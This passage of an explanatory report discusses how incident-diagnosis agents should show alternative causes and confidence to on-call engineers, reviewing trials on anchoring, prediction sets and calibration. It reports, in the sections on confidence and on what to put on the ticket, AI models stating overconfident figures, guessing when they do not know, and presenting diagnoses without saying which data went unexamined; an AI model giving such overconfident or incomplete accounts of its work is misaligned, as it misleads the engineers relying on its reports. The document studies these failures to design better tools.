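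These figures are adjusted for differences between doctors and cases. The AI clearly helped doctors get the right answer onto their lists. The evidence that it helped them put that answer first is inconclusive, which matters for an engineer who has to act on one cause at a time. Most of the benefit of a longer list came from the second entry, which added about 14 points with AI, while the third added four.

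When the AI was wrong, doctors who could not see its suggestions still made the same mistake 38.8% of the time. The rate was 17 percentage points higher among doctors who could see them, and only that difference could be due to the AI's influence. The difference was based on only 98 consultations and was not statistically significant.

The trial's unadjusted counts also suggest that the doctors had trouble telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. Seeing the AI's list raised their agreement with its main suggestion by about 18 points when it was right (from 64% to 82%) and by about 16 points when it was wrong (from 40% to 57%). If the list had helped them weigh the alternatives, we would expect agreement to rise much more when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

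Consultations with AI took 35 seconds longer on average, an increase of 10.7%. The AI seemed to help by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and to do harm by eight points in the easiest quarter. But the researchers defined difficulty by how the doctors without AI had done. If those doctors happened to get a case wrong, it counted as hard, which would make the AI look helpful even if it had done nothing. Similarly, cases they got right by luck would count as easy and make the AI look harmful.

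The trial tested a product of Medsys AI, which is also among the authors' affiliations. The doctors who marked the answers didn't know which consultations had involved AI, and the data are public, so this is a reason to treat the result with care but not to dismiss it. A bigger limitation for deciding how many hypotheses to show is that the trial compared a list with no help and had no group that saw only the AI's first choice.

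### Lists that contain the truth at a chosen rate

A prediction set is a list of possible answers whose length varies so that it includes the right one in a chosen share of cases. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain and criticise this method in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*.

Suppose the shop has 19 past incidents with known causes, none of which the agent has seen. For each incident, it notes the probability that the agent gave to the true cause and subtracts it from 1. The resulting score is low if the agent thought the true cause likely and high if it didn't. The shop wants its lists to contain the true cause 90% of the time. With *n* incidents and an accepted error rate *α*, the threshold is the score in position

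(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

when the scores run from lowest to highest. Here that is 20 × 0.9, so the 18th of the 19 scores. If the 18th score is 0.92, the list for a new incident includes every cause to which the agent gives a probability of at least 8%. At 02:14 it would therefore include the deployment and the network fault but leave out the slow database.

This works because a new incident of the same kind as the old ones is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are ranked. In 18 of those places, its score is no higher than the threshold, so the list contains the true cause. The method works even if the agent's probabilities are inaccurate, though poor ones produce long lists. Higher rates require more past incidents. A 99% rate would call for the 20th score, and there are only 19, so the shop could guarantee that rate only by listing every cause.

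Hullman and colleagues stress that the chosen rate is an average. A particular list may have more or less than a 90% chance of containing the true cause. For example, if nine in ten incidents are familiar and their lists contain the true cause 95% of the time, the overall rate is 90% even if lists for unfamiliar incidents contain it only 45% of the time. The rate also varies with which past incidents happen to be in the sample. With only 19 of them, the true rate could easily be 80% or 97%.

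Conformal prediction fails if new incidents differ from those used to set the threshold. The incidents an agent escalates to engineers are harder than the rest, so a threshold set on all of its incidents would give those engineers lists that miss the true cause too often. The team would need to set a separate threshold using only escalated incidents. It would also have to sort causes into fixed groups, such as deployments, network faults and database faults, because the method needs a score for every possible answer and an agent normally writes free text.

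### Trials of prediction sets

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether such lists help people. They gave each of 450 members of the public one of three tasks: recognising an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. A third of the participants had no help, a third always saw the AI's three best guesses, and a third saw a prediction set. The researchers set the thresholds so that the two kinds of list contained the correct answer about equally often.

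People were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed lists of three on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. Prediction sets did not consistently make them faster or slower. The sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 entries and helped most when they contained one, so part of the benefit came from not showing alternatives when the AI's uncertainty was low. On two of the three tasks, the AI's first guess was still more accurate than people who had its help, and no group saw only that guess.

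Zhang and colleagues did include such a group. Their 600 participants got no AI help, one guess, ten guesses or a prediction set, and the single guess and the ten guesses came with the AI's stated probabilities. Overall accuracy was 41% without AI, 63% with one guess, 64% with ten and 66% with a prediction set, so the choice of display made little difference overall. Differences appeared on photographs that the researchers had spoiled with heavy blur, snow or frost, which the AI had not learned to handle.

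| Spoiled photographs | No AI | One guess | Ten guesses | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the AI | | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Hard, shorter prediction sets | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard, longer prediction sets | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

A single guess worked best on the easy photographs, where the AI was usually right, but on the hard ones, people who saw a single guess did worse than people with no AI. The second row is the best evidence here that a list can prevent this harm. But the "shorter" sets in that row averaged 30 labels and the longer ones 91, out of a thousand possible labels. Lists that long probably helped by reminding people of labels they would not have thought of. An on-call engineer doesn't need reminding that networks fail, and nobody could test 30 causes during an outage.

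Because the AI produces longer lists for harder images, image difficulty may partly explain why people were generally less accurate with longer lists on ordinary photographs. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) separated the effects of length and difficulty by showing 2,751 people the same images with lists of different lengths. Among images of similar difficulty, people did better with shorter lists, except on the easiest images. They also did better when they had to choose from the list than when they could reject it and pick something else. People alone were right 76% of the time and the AI 85%, so some of those who rejected the list were probably rejecting a better judgement than their own.

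Forcing responders to choose from a list of causes would be reckless in an outage, because the true cause may not be on it. Restricting what people can do is less drastic. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a wildfire-fighting game. When an AI limited which burning areas players could choose, they did about 30% better than people playing alone, but only about 2% better than the AI playing alone.

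None of these participants needed professional expertise. *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 62 cardiologists read heart traces more accurately with a single suggested diagnosis or a set of them. They were significantly more accurate with sets. The benefit was about half a standard deviation in complex cases, and about two thirds of one for cardiologists with under ten years' experience. The researchers wrote the advice and presented it as an AI's, so the size of the benefit depends partly on how often they made the single suggestion wrong. Still, this is the most direct evidence that professionals do better with several diagnoses than with one. The benefit in complex cases is encouraging for incidents that reach a person because an agent could not solve them.

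### Evidence without a recommendation

A list still gives the engineer the agent's conclusions. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which decision aids give the evidence for and against each option, including options the person suggests, instead of recommending answers. At the shop, the engineer might ask whether the deployment was the cause and see that the exhausted pool supports this but the errors at 01:55 count against it. The engineer could then ask the same about the network.

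Le, Miller and colleagues tested the idea in *Towards the New XAI* (2024) with people judging house prices. Those who saw evidence for and against each option made more accurate decisions, and relied on the AI less, than those who got a recommendation. They were also slightly more likely to disregard the AI when it was right. The participants were under no real pressure, whereas responders may not have time during an outage to ask about one hypothesis after another.

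An agent that gives no recommendation can still steer people through its choice of evidence, as the AI's markings did in the nursing experiment. An agent that never compared the zones would present a tidy page of evidence on the deployment but omit the most important fact.

*JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic agent for software that breaks each hypothesis into checkable claims, such as "errors appear in every zone". Several AI experts then use the data to mark each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided. The engineer receives the leading hypothesis, the alternatives that remain plausible, the evidence that conflicts with them, the evidence still missing and the next checks to run. The agent can also end an investigation as "stalled" instead of announcing a cause.

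In one incident, a surge of connections overloaded a server, and its storage was also performing poorly. A version of the agent without this machinery identified the disks as the cause. The full version listed an application overwhelmed by the connections as the most likely cause, kept storage as an alternative, and suggested a check to help decide between them.

On 66 real incidents, the full version scored 57.7 out of 100 for its final diagnosis, compared with 51.0 for the simpler one. The full version took 457 seconds on average, compared with 316. GPT-5.4 graded the diagnoses against reference accounts written by engineers. Bi and colleagues did not test whether engineers who read the output find the cause more often, or whether they read past the first hypothesis.

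They did vary the number of hypotheses the agent considered, on ten of the incidents.

| Hypotheses | Score for the diagnosis | Score for the reasoning | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.6 | 53.1 | 449 seconds |
| 3 | 55.7 | 53.9 | 514 seconds |
| 4 | 53.2 | 60.0 | 1,213 seconds |

Ten incidents are too few to show that two hypotheses are better than four. Four hypotheses also got a higher reasoning score partly because the marking rewards an agent for handling alternatives. The increase in time is harder to dismiss, because going from three hypotheses to four more than doubled the time, to 20 minutes, as long as the shop's mistaken rollback.

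The agent ranks hypotheses by adding up the support for each and subtracting the contradictions. Bi and colleagues say clearly that the resulting score is not a probability. Three minor findings that fit the deployment hypothesis could outweigh the early errors, although by the earlier calculation those errors alone should divide its odds by ten.

### Arguing against the first answer

A team could also leave the agent's output unchanged and ask responders to argue against its diagnosis. In 2000 the psychologists Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a price that was either too high or too low. The experts' valuations moved towards the price they had heard. The gap between the two groups narrowed when the researchers first asked for reasons that price might be wrong, a technique called "consider the opposite". Anchoring may occur because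 the first number brings to mind mostly facts that fit it. If so, listing objections would help by bringing to mind facts that don't.

An on-call version would be one line on the ticket: "What would you expect to see if the deployment were *not* the cause?" This may well prompt an engineer to check when the errors began. However, while a car expert can list a car's faults from memory, an engineer who has not yet opened the graph by zone doesn't know what it shows, so the question has to lead to a test.

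Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. In 2002 Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker studied hindsight bias, the feeling that an outcome was bound to happen. They asked people to think of either two or ten ways a historical event could have turned out differently. People who had to find ten were more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. An engineer who struggles to name a fifth possible cause besides the deployment could likewise conclude that there are few alternatives.

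General training in such habits also failed to help in a 2014 trial by Sherbino and colleagues, where medical students who learned strategies for catching their own diagnostic biases made no fewer errors than students who had not. This result fits Al Essa and colleagues' view that such errors come from missing knowledge.

Richards Heuer of the CIA developed a more elaborate method, analysis of competing hypotheses, for intelligence analysts. The analyst makes a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst then prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. In the shop's table, the exhausted connection pool would be consistent with all three causes, so a responder could see at a glance that it doesn't help choose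 between them.

The method is popular, but its results are poor. In 2018 Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami compared intelligence analysts who had just learned it with colleagues who used no particular method. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's probability judgements were slightly more accurate. An earlier experiment by Lehner and colleagues found that the method reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional experience of analysis. Experienced engineers are probably more like the professionals, so there is little reason to make them fill in a full table during an outage.

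### Choosing the length

Since each listed hypothesis needs a test, a team can decide whether to include one by comparing how long its test takes with how much time it might save. A mistaken rollback wastes 20 minutes, so a one-minute test is worthwhile if it would reveal a rival cause with more than a 5% chance of being true. At the agent's stated probabilities, testing for a network fault saves two minutes on average and testing for a slow database saves 1.2, so both are just about worth including. A cause with a 2% chance is not, unless missing it would do far more harm, as when a fault is deleting records.

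The prediction set left out the slow database because its threshold depends only on how often the list should include the true cause, not on how much harm missing a cause would do or how quickly someone could rule it out. The 5% rule factors in both, but it depends on the agent's probabilities being roughly right.

For most incidents, this suggests listing two or three distinct causes and a line for "something else" to remind the engineer that the list may be incomplete. Causes with the same fix should share an entry. The agent can put the quickest test first instead of the most likely cause, so that even an engineer who reads only one line runs a test that could rule out the deployment. No experiment has compared that order with the usual one, but a team could easily try both in its drills.

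Often the agent can run the tests itself. Yang and colleagues had experts attach a check to most causes in their catalogue in advance, and their system runs the checks for the few causes it suspects. This worked much better than running every check and giving a language model all the results, because trivial variations in the results easily misled the model. If the shop's agent had run the three tests in the table, it would have found at 02:14 that the errors began too early and in only one zone, and the deployment would have dropped from the top of the list. The engineer could then spend the time on a test the agent has no permission to run, such as moving a little traffic out of the faulty zone.

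## Showing how confident the AI is

The shop's ticket lists an 80% chance that the deployment is the cause. An engineer can use that number to decide how much to check the diagnosis, but only if the agent is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About eight in ten of the diagnoses that a calibrated agent rates at 80% are correct.

A calibrated confidence score can still be useless, as Lin, Lan and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review that includes some original experiments. Suppose an agent reports 75% confidence in its diagnosis in each of 100 incidents and is right in 75 of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but the 25 wrong diagnoses have the same score as the 75 right ones, so the score doesn't help an engineer with time to check only some of them decide which to check. The engineer also needs discrimination,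 which means that the agent gives right diagnoses higher confidence than wrong ones.

### Three agents that are right 75% of the time

The table compares that agent with two others, also invented. Each handles 100 incidents and is right in 75.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Right diagnoses | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 75% in all 100 | 75 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
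| Sorting | 95% in 60, 45% in 40 | 57 and 18 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.82 |
| Overconfident | 99% in 60, 85% in 40 | 57 and 18 | 0.184 | 0.192 | 0.82 |

To find the expected calibration error, we group diagnoses by stated confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. The overconfident agent states 99% confidence in 60% of its diagnoses, of which 95% are right, and 85% confidence in the other 40%, of which 45% are right. Its error is therefore 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.40, or 0.184.

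The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*c* − *y*)²

A right diagnosis with 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025, so lower scores are better. The last column gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right diagnosis has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

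Calibration error can be the same for an agent that gives every diagnosis the same confidence and one that gives lower confidence to diagnoses more likely to be wrong. The second agent is much more useful, because an engineer who checked only its 40 low-confidence diagnoses would be checking 22 of its 25 mistakes. It also gets a better Brier score.

The overconfident agent has the worst Brier score of the three, but a team could correct its figures by displaying 45% in place of 85% and 95% in place of 99%. This kind of correction would not help the constant agent, because its figures don't indicate which diagnoses are weaker.

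### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. Lin and colleagues cite research that found large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that tuning on human feedback could make their stated confidence too high. Agents are harder to judge because they work through many steps. In the review's experiments, with four models and up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a run.

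The developers of *ARGUS* tried asking too. They dropped the idea because the figures were uncalibrated and changed between runs of the same scenario.

A team also cannot reliably calculate confidence in a diagnosis by multiplying the agent's confidence in each step, because the steps may depend on each other. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that are each right half the time, where multiplying gives a 25% chance that both are right. If the same hidden fact decides both steps, they are both right half the time. If one is right only when the other is wrong, they are never both right. In a real investigation, one misread graph can make every later step wrong.

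In repeated sampling, a team runs the agent ten times and uses the share of runs that agree as the confidence, instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. The team has to group the answers by meaning, because "the release leaks connections" and "the new code fails to return connections" are the same diagnosis. Ten full investigations cost about ten times as much as one.

A more serious problem is that an agent can repeat the same mistake. The agents that Clark and colleagues tested on a faulty disk gave the same wrong diagnosis every time, so repeated sampling would have given it a confidence of nearly 100%.

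The third method uses a separate estimator that compares the diagnosis with past incidents. *PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes one built for cloud incidents at a large company. For each new incident, the system finds about 15 similar ones with known causes. GPT-4 first judges, several times, whether those incidents provide enough evidence to assess the new one. It then scores the proposed cause against them. A formula fitted on 2,000 other incidents converts the two scores into a confidence figure.

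In the main test, GPT-4 made the diagnoses and was right 43.4% of the time. PACE-LM's calibration error on them was 0.082, compared with 0.261 for the unadjusted score for the proposed cause. Fitting a formula to that score alone reduced the error only to 0.157, so it helped to ask first whether there was enough evidence to judge.

An estimator that always gave 43%, the overall success rate, would also have a calibration error near zero, so PACE-LM's error of 0.082 doesn't establish that it can pick out the bad diagnoses. Better evidence is that people judged 86% of the diagnoses it rated at 80% or above to be clearly similar to the true cause, about twice the overall success rate. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 did most of the other marking.

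*ARGUS*, published three years later, uses a fixed rule instead of estimating a probability. The rule assigns one of five labels, from "Very Low" to "Very High", based on the share of the agent's data requests that succeeded and on how many other kinds of source, such as written procedures and past incidents, contributed to the investigation.

This label is consistent and easy to audit, but it measures how well the agent's search went, and a smooth search can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Applying the rule to the paper's ten staged incidents gives seven "Very High" labels and three "High" ones. Reviewers gave full marks for correctness to all three "High" diagnoses but to only five of the seven "Very High" ones. Ten incidents are too few to show that the label is misleading, but they offer no evidence that it helps.

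### How well current models know when they are wrong

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects published results on how well models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. On realistic factual questions, most discrimination scores fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In one example from the paper, a model would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5% by staying silent when unsure. The sorting agent in the table could make the same reduction by withholding 18 of its 75 right answers, so real agents may well be less helpful.

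Most leading models rarely decline to answer, according to the same paper. Artificial Analysis measures this with its AA-Omniscience test, which penalises wrong answers and allows models to decline. The firm defines the hallucination rate as how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly.

| Model | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
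| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The first figure comes from the firm's November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* and the others from its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*

The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, including those it left unanswered. A model that got 60 of 100 questions right and answered 59% of the other 40 wrongly would give about 24 wrong answers out of 84. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the lowest rate, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

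These figures come from tests of factual questions, where a model has only its memory to draw on. A diagnostic agent can run another query, so a team can't conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra would name a false cause in 59% of the outages it fails to diagnose. But the range from 4% to 59% is a good reason to test whether an agent reports when it hasn't identified the cause.

### What people do with the number

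*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports the most encouraging trial of a confidence display. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a flight simulator with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice forming on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw its continually updated confidence. The pilots who saw the aid's confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

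This display seems to have reduced the same problem that an engineer has when they repeat a failed rollback. However, it kept changing during the flight, so it could warn the pilots when they needed to reconsider. An 80% figure that stays on the ticket from 02:14 until after the rollback has failed could make the problem worse.

An updated figure could fall sharply at 02:34. Suppose the probability that the deployment is to blame is 69% before the rollback, which is what the agent's record justified. Suppose also that errors continue after a rollback in 5% of the incidents caused by a deployment and in 95% of the others. When the errors continue, the probability should fall to about 10%.

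Showing an AI's confidence can change when people rely on it without making their decisions more accurate. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people online to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and an AI's. Some were also shown the AI's confidence, expressed as how often it was right on similar cases ("N times out of 10"). Those who saw this figure relied on the AI more when its confidence was above 80%. The others relied on it about equally often whether it was sure or unsure.

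The participants' final predictions were no more accurate, though. By themselves, the participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the cases that were hard for the AI were hard for people too. When someone ignored the AI because its confidence was low, their own answer was no better on average. Engineers, unlike the participants, can respond to low confidence by collecting more evidence, so the confidence figure is most useful when it leads them to run a test.

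When an agent doesn't give a number for its confidence, people have to infer it from the agent's writing, and they do this badly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 122 people read language models' answers and explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with discrimination between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

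In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People's confidence rose as the wording went from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised people's confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An agent that writes four paragraphs about an exhausted connection pool may therefore seem more convincing than one that writes a sentence, even if the extra paragraphs contain no useful evidence.

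The researchers also analysed only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, when people answered the multiple-choice questions themselves with the AI's help, matched wording did not make them more accurate. Few of them had the knowledge to improve on the model's answer. The models, such as GPT-3.5, are also old, but the effect of length comes from readers and may well persist with newer models.

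More recent trials have not found an ideal format. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Explaining the AI's uncertainty had no detectable effect on their confidence, compared with explaining its verdict or giving no explanation.

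Strong wording can also make people reject an AI's judgment. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) gave people an AI's verdicts on whether statements were lies, in five degrees of confidence from "indecisive" to "very confident". People tended to wrongly reject the verdict when the AI confidently called a statement a lie. Accusing someone of lying is a delicate matter, so engineers may not react the same way to an agent that confidently blames a server.

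Colours can have the same drawback as the red triangle on the dog X-rays. If a ticket turned red at 80% confidence, engineers might treat 79% and 81% as very different. Showing the percentage instead avoids that jump.

The six on-call engineers interviewed for *ARGUS* disagreed about whether to have a confidence label. Two found it useful, while three either ignored it under stress or considered it harmful. One worried that showing high confidence too early would "guide the team into the wrong direction".

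Some experimental evidence supports that worry when the displayed confidence is too high. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared calibrated displays with overconfident and underconfident ones. The overconfident display reduced the accuracy people gained from the AI by about 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 7.9), because people followed more of its wrong advice. The underconfident display was harmful too, because it made people reject good advice. A team that lowers every confidence figure to be safe can therefore make its engineers worse at diagnosing incidents.

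### Explanations that did not protect clinicians

Developers sometimes add explanations, hoping people will notice when the AI is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Each clinician read descriptions of patients whose breathing was failing and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They judged two cases without AI, then six with it. The AI's predictions were systematically biased in three of those six.

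| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations marked the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the AI, which were sometimes plainly irrelevant. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models relied on features such as low bone density, and the explanations highlighted this. Clinicians who saw the explanations did only 2.3 points better with the biased AI than those who did not (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The explanations may have helped a little, but they fell far short of undoing the harm caused by the biased AI.

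Unlike the trial of doctors who used ChatGPT-4o, this study compared wrong advice with no advice, so the loss of 11.3 points is good evidence of harm. The explanations were images, and a written explanation of an outage might work better or worse. But even a clear explanation may leave the engineer to notice that the reasoning is bad. If the shop's agent said it blamed the deployment because the connection pool was exhausted, the engineer would still have to realise that a network fault could explain this too.

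### What to put on the ticket

An incident tool can show more than one kind of information about how reliable a diagnosis is. At 02:14, the shop's ticket could contain four items.

| Item | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| Confidence for each hypothesis | Deployment 69%, network fault 16%, slow database 9%, something else 6% |
| Record on similar incidents | When this agent blamed a deployment, it was right in 18 of 26 incidents |
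| Data not examined | Errors by zone, network dashboards |
| What would change the diagnosis | Errors that began before 01:58, or errors in only one zone |

To get the figures for the hypotheses, the team started with the agent's own 80%, 10%, 6% and 4%, lowered the first to match the agent's track record, and divided the difference among the others in proportion. A figure for each hypothesis shows the engineer that the network fault is a serious possibility, which "80% confident" alone does not. The corrected figures also help the engineer decide which tests are worth spending a minute on.

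The record is easier to interpret than a percentage because "18 of 26" shows how little evidence there is. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 83%. The record should cover only incidents that reach an engineer, because the agent is likely to be less accurate on those than it is overall.

An AI agent can name the right cause of an incident without having confirmed it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested models on 754 staged faults in two software systems. GPT-5 found the right cause without gathering all the evidence needed to confirm it in 33.1% of cases in one system and 29.4% in the other. A responder can't tell such a diagnosis from a properly tested one unless the ticket lists the data the agent didn't examine.

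In one real incident described in *ARGUS*, the agent correctly reported that a server could not download a piece of software. It did not find out that an automatic clean-up rule had deleted the software from Amazon's cloud, because it had no access to that data. The engineers couldn't tell from its report that anything was missing. *ARGUS* lists failed data requests in a section that engineers must click to open, but that list cannot include data the agent never tried to read.

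The tool should compare what the agent read with a fixed list of the company's data sources, instead of asking the agent what it missed. For a checkout incident, the list would include errors by zone and the state of the network. The ticket should show any sources the agent didn't read beside the diagnosis, where an engineer in a hurry will see them.

The last item is the most directly useful because it tells the engineer which observation to look for. It also sets a standard before anyone has defended the diagnosis. An engineer who has read that errors before 01:58 would be evidence against the deployment as the cause will find it harder to blame their timestamps on a badly set clock. The agent can be wrong about what would count against a diagnosis, so a team might prepare these observations in advance for common causes.

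No experiment has compared these four items during an incident. If the ticket has room for only two, the unexamined data and the observations that would change the diagnosis are probably the better choice, because an engineer can check both. A confidence figure of 69% on its own only indicates how worried to be. Teams could test this in their drills by giving some responders the figure and others these two items.

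### Recalibrating with few incidents

Recalibrating means replacing the agent's stated confidence with its past accuracy at that confidence level. If the agent was right in 70% of the incidents where its stated confidence was about 80%, the ticket shows 70%.

The correction stops being valid when the agent or the incidents change. A new model may express confidence very differently, as the Artificial Analysis figures suggest. A new data source may make the agent better at finding network faults but no better at judging deployments. If the company's engineers make deployments safer, deployments will cause fewer incidents, and the agent will be wrong more often when it blames a deployment.

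Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also cite research suggesting that frequent updates to an AI can confuse people, even when its overall accuracy improves. People learn which cases an AI handles well, and after an update they may trust it in cases it no longer handles well.

After changing the model, a team can run the new agent on saved data from old incidents and recalculate the record. This is less useful after a big change to the software, because the old incidents come from a system that no longer exists. Until enough new incidents have occurred, the ticket should show "no record for this version" instead of the old figure.

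Most teams have very few incidents to work with. PACE-LM could search 98,308 past incidents, plus the 2,000 its developers used to fit the formula, while *ARGUS* had ten past incident reports. Of the six engineers interviewed for the *ARGUS* study, one handled about 30 incidents a month, another about 12, and the others fewer than five.

Suppose the shop's agent stated about 80% confidence in its diagnosis in each of 20 incidents and was right in 14. Its accuracy would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 85%, so the agent could be badly overconfident or perfectly calibrated. If it were right in 140 of 200, the interval would narrow to roughly 63% to 76%, and the team could be fairly sure that 80% was too high. At 12 incidents a month, collecting 200 would take almost 17 months, and the team would probably have changed the model by then.

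Calibration error is also misleading in small samples. The constant agent has a true error of zero, but its measured error on 20 incidents would average about 0.08 by chance alone, almost the same as PACE-LM's error on a far larger test.

A few dozen incidents are enough for one rough correction, such as one based on how often the agent is right when it blames a deployment, but not for a separate correction for every service and level of confidence. A team can add staged failures to its sample, but should report them separately because they may be easier to diagnose than real ones.

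Several of the *ARGUS* engineers proposed a rule that needs no past incidents. The confidence label could never be higher than the evidence supported, and gaps in the evidence could lower it. Under that rule, the shop's ticket could not have shown high confidence in the deployment at 02:14, because the agent had not compared the zones.

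## Checking the diagnosis during an incident

Suppose the shop uses none of these ways of delaying or displaying a diagnosis. At 02:14 the ticket lists the deployment as the cause, with 80% confidence, and recommends a rollback. The engineer can still check the diagnosis without keeping customers waiting, as in the following example.

| Time | What the engineer does | What supports the practice |
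|---|---|---|
| 02:14 | Sees that all the errors are in one zone and starts moving traffic out of it | Experience alone |
| 02:15 | Tells colleagues that the agent blames the deployment and that nobody has checked | Experience alone |
| 02:16 | Finds that the errors began before the deployment, and doesn't roll back | Indirect evidence from experiments |
| 02:17 | Writes down which result would reopen the question | Mixed results from trials in medicine |
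| 02:19 | Finishes moving traffic, and customers can pay again | |
| 02:24 | Asks a network specialist to look at the zone before reading the chat | Case studies and mixed results from medicine |
| 02:50 | Hands over the evidence along with the conclusion | Experiments on AI models, not people |

Customers can pay 15 minutes before the mistaken rollback would have finished. The incident is invented and its tests give unusually clear results, so this outcome isn't evidence that the procedure works. No experiment has tested the whole sequence in an outage.

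### Restoring service first

The engineer can stop sending customers to a failing zone without knowing why it is failing. They only need to see where the errors are, so the graph of errors by zone is the first one to open.

Moving traffic has its own risk, because the other two zones each go from a third of the traffic to half, a 50% increase, and could fail too if they were already busy. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, is Google's 2026 account of AI in site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping its services running. It notes that taking a group of machines out of service may be low-risk normally but high-risk during a regional peak. At two in the morning, the shop's other two zones probably have room for the extra traffic.

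The move also tests the agent's diagnosis. The new code runs in all three zones, so if it were leaking connections, customers would keep getting errors whichever zone the shop sent them to.

Some quick fixes give misleading results. Restarting the checkout servers would clear the hanging connections, and customers could pay for a few minutes until the pool ran out again. A rollback usually restarts the servers too, so an engineer who sees errors drop right after one may blame the deployment when the network is about to cause the same failure again.

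A rollback helps only if a recent change caused the incident, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that rollbacks are also becoming riskier. When AI helps a company release dozens of changes in quick succession, returning to an older version can remove bug fixes and security patches released since. They recommend switching off only the faulty feature or having AI write a fix quickly. Both remedies require knowing which feature is faulty, so a wrong diagnosis would matter even more than with a rollback.

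### Saying whose idea it is

At 02:15 the engineer writes in the incident chat: "Agent blames the 01:58 deploy, not checked. Errors are all in one zone, moving traffic out." This is only a sentence longer than "Bad deploy, rolling back", and a colleague who joins later can tell that the deployment is only a suspected cause.

*'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026) includes answers from John Allspaw, who studied the Etsy outage, and Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs on why the source of a claim matters. Allspaw says that how much responders question a colleague's claim depends on their past experience with that person and on how the person reached it. Long says people give more weight to an engineer who has known the system for five years than to a new hire. Long finds that AI is usually "often wrong, never in doubt", and that its "wall of text" takes much more effort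 to evaluate during an incident than a colleague's brief assertion.

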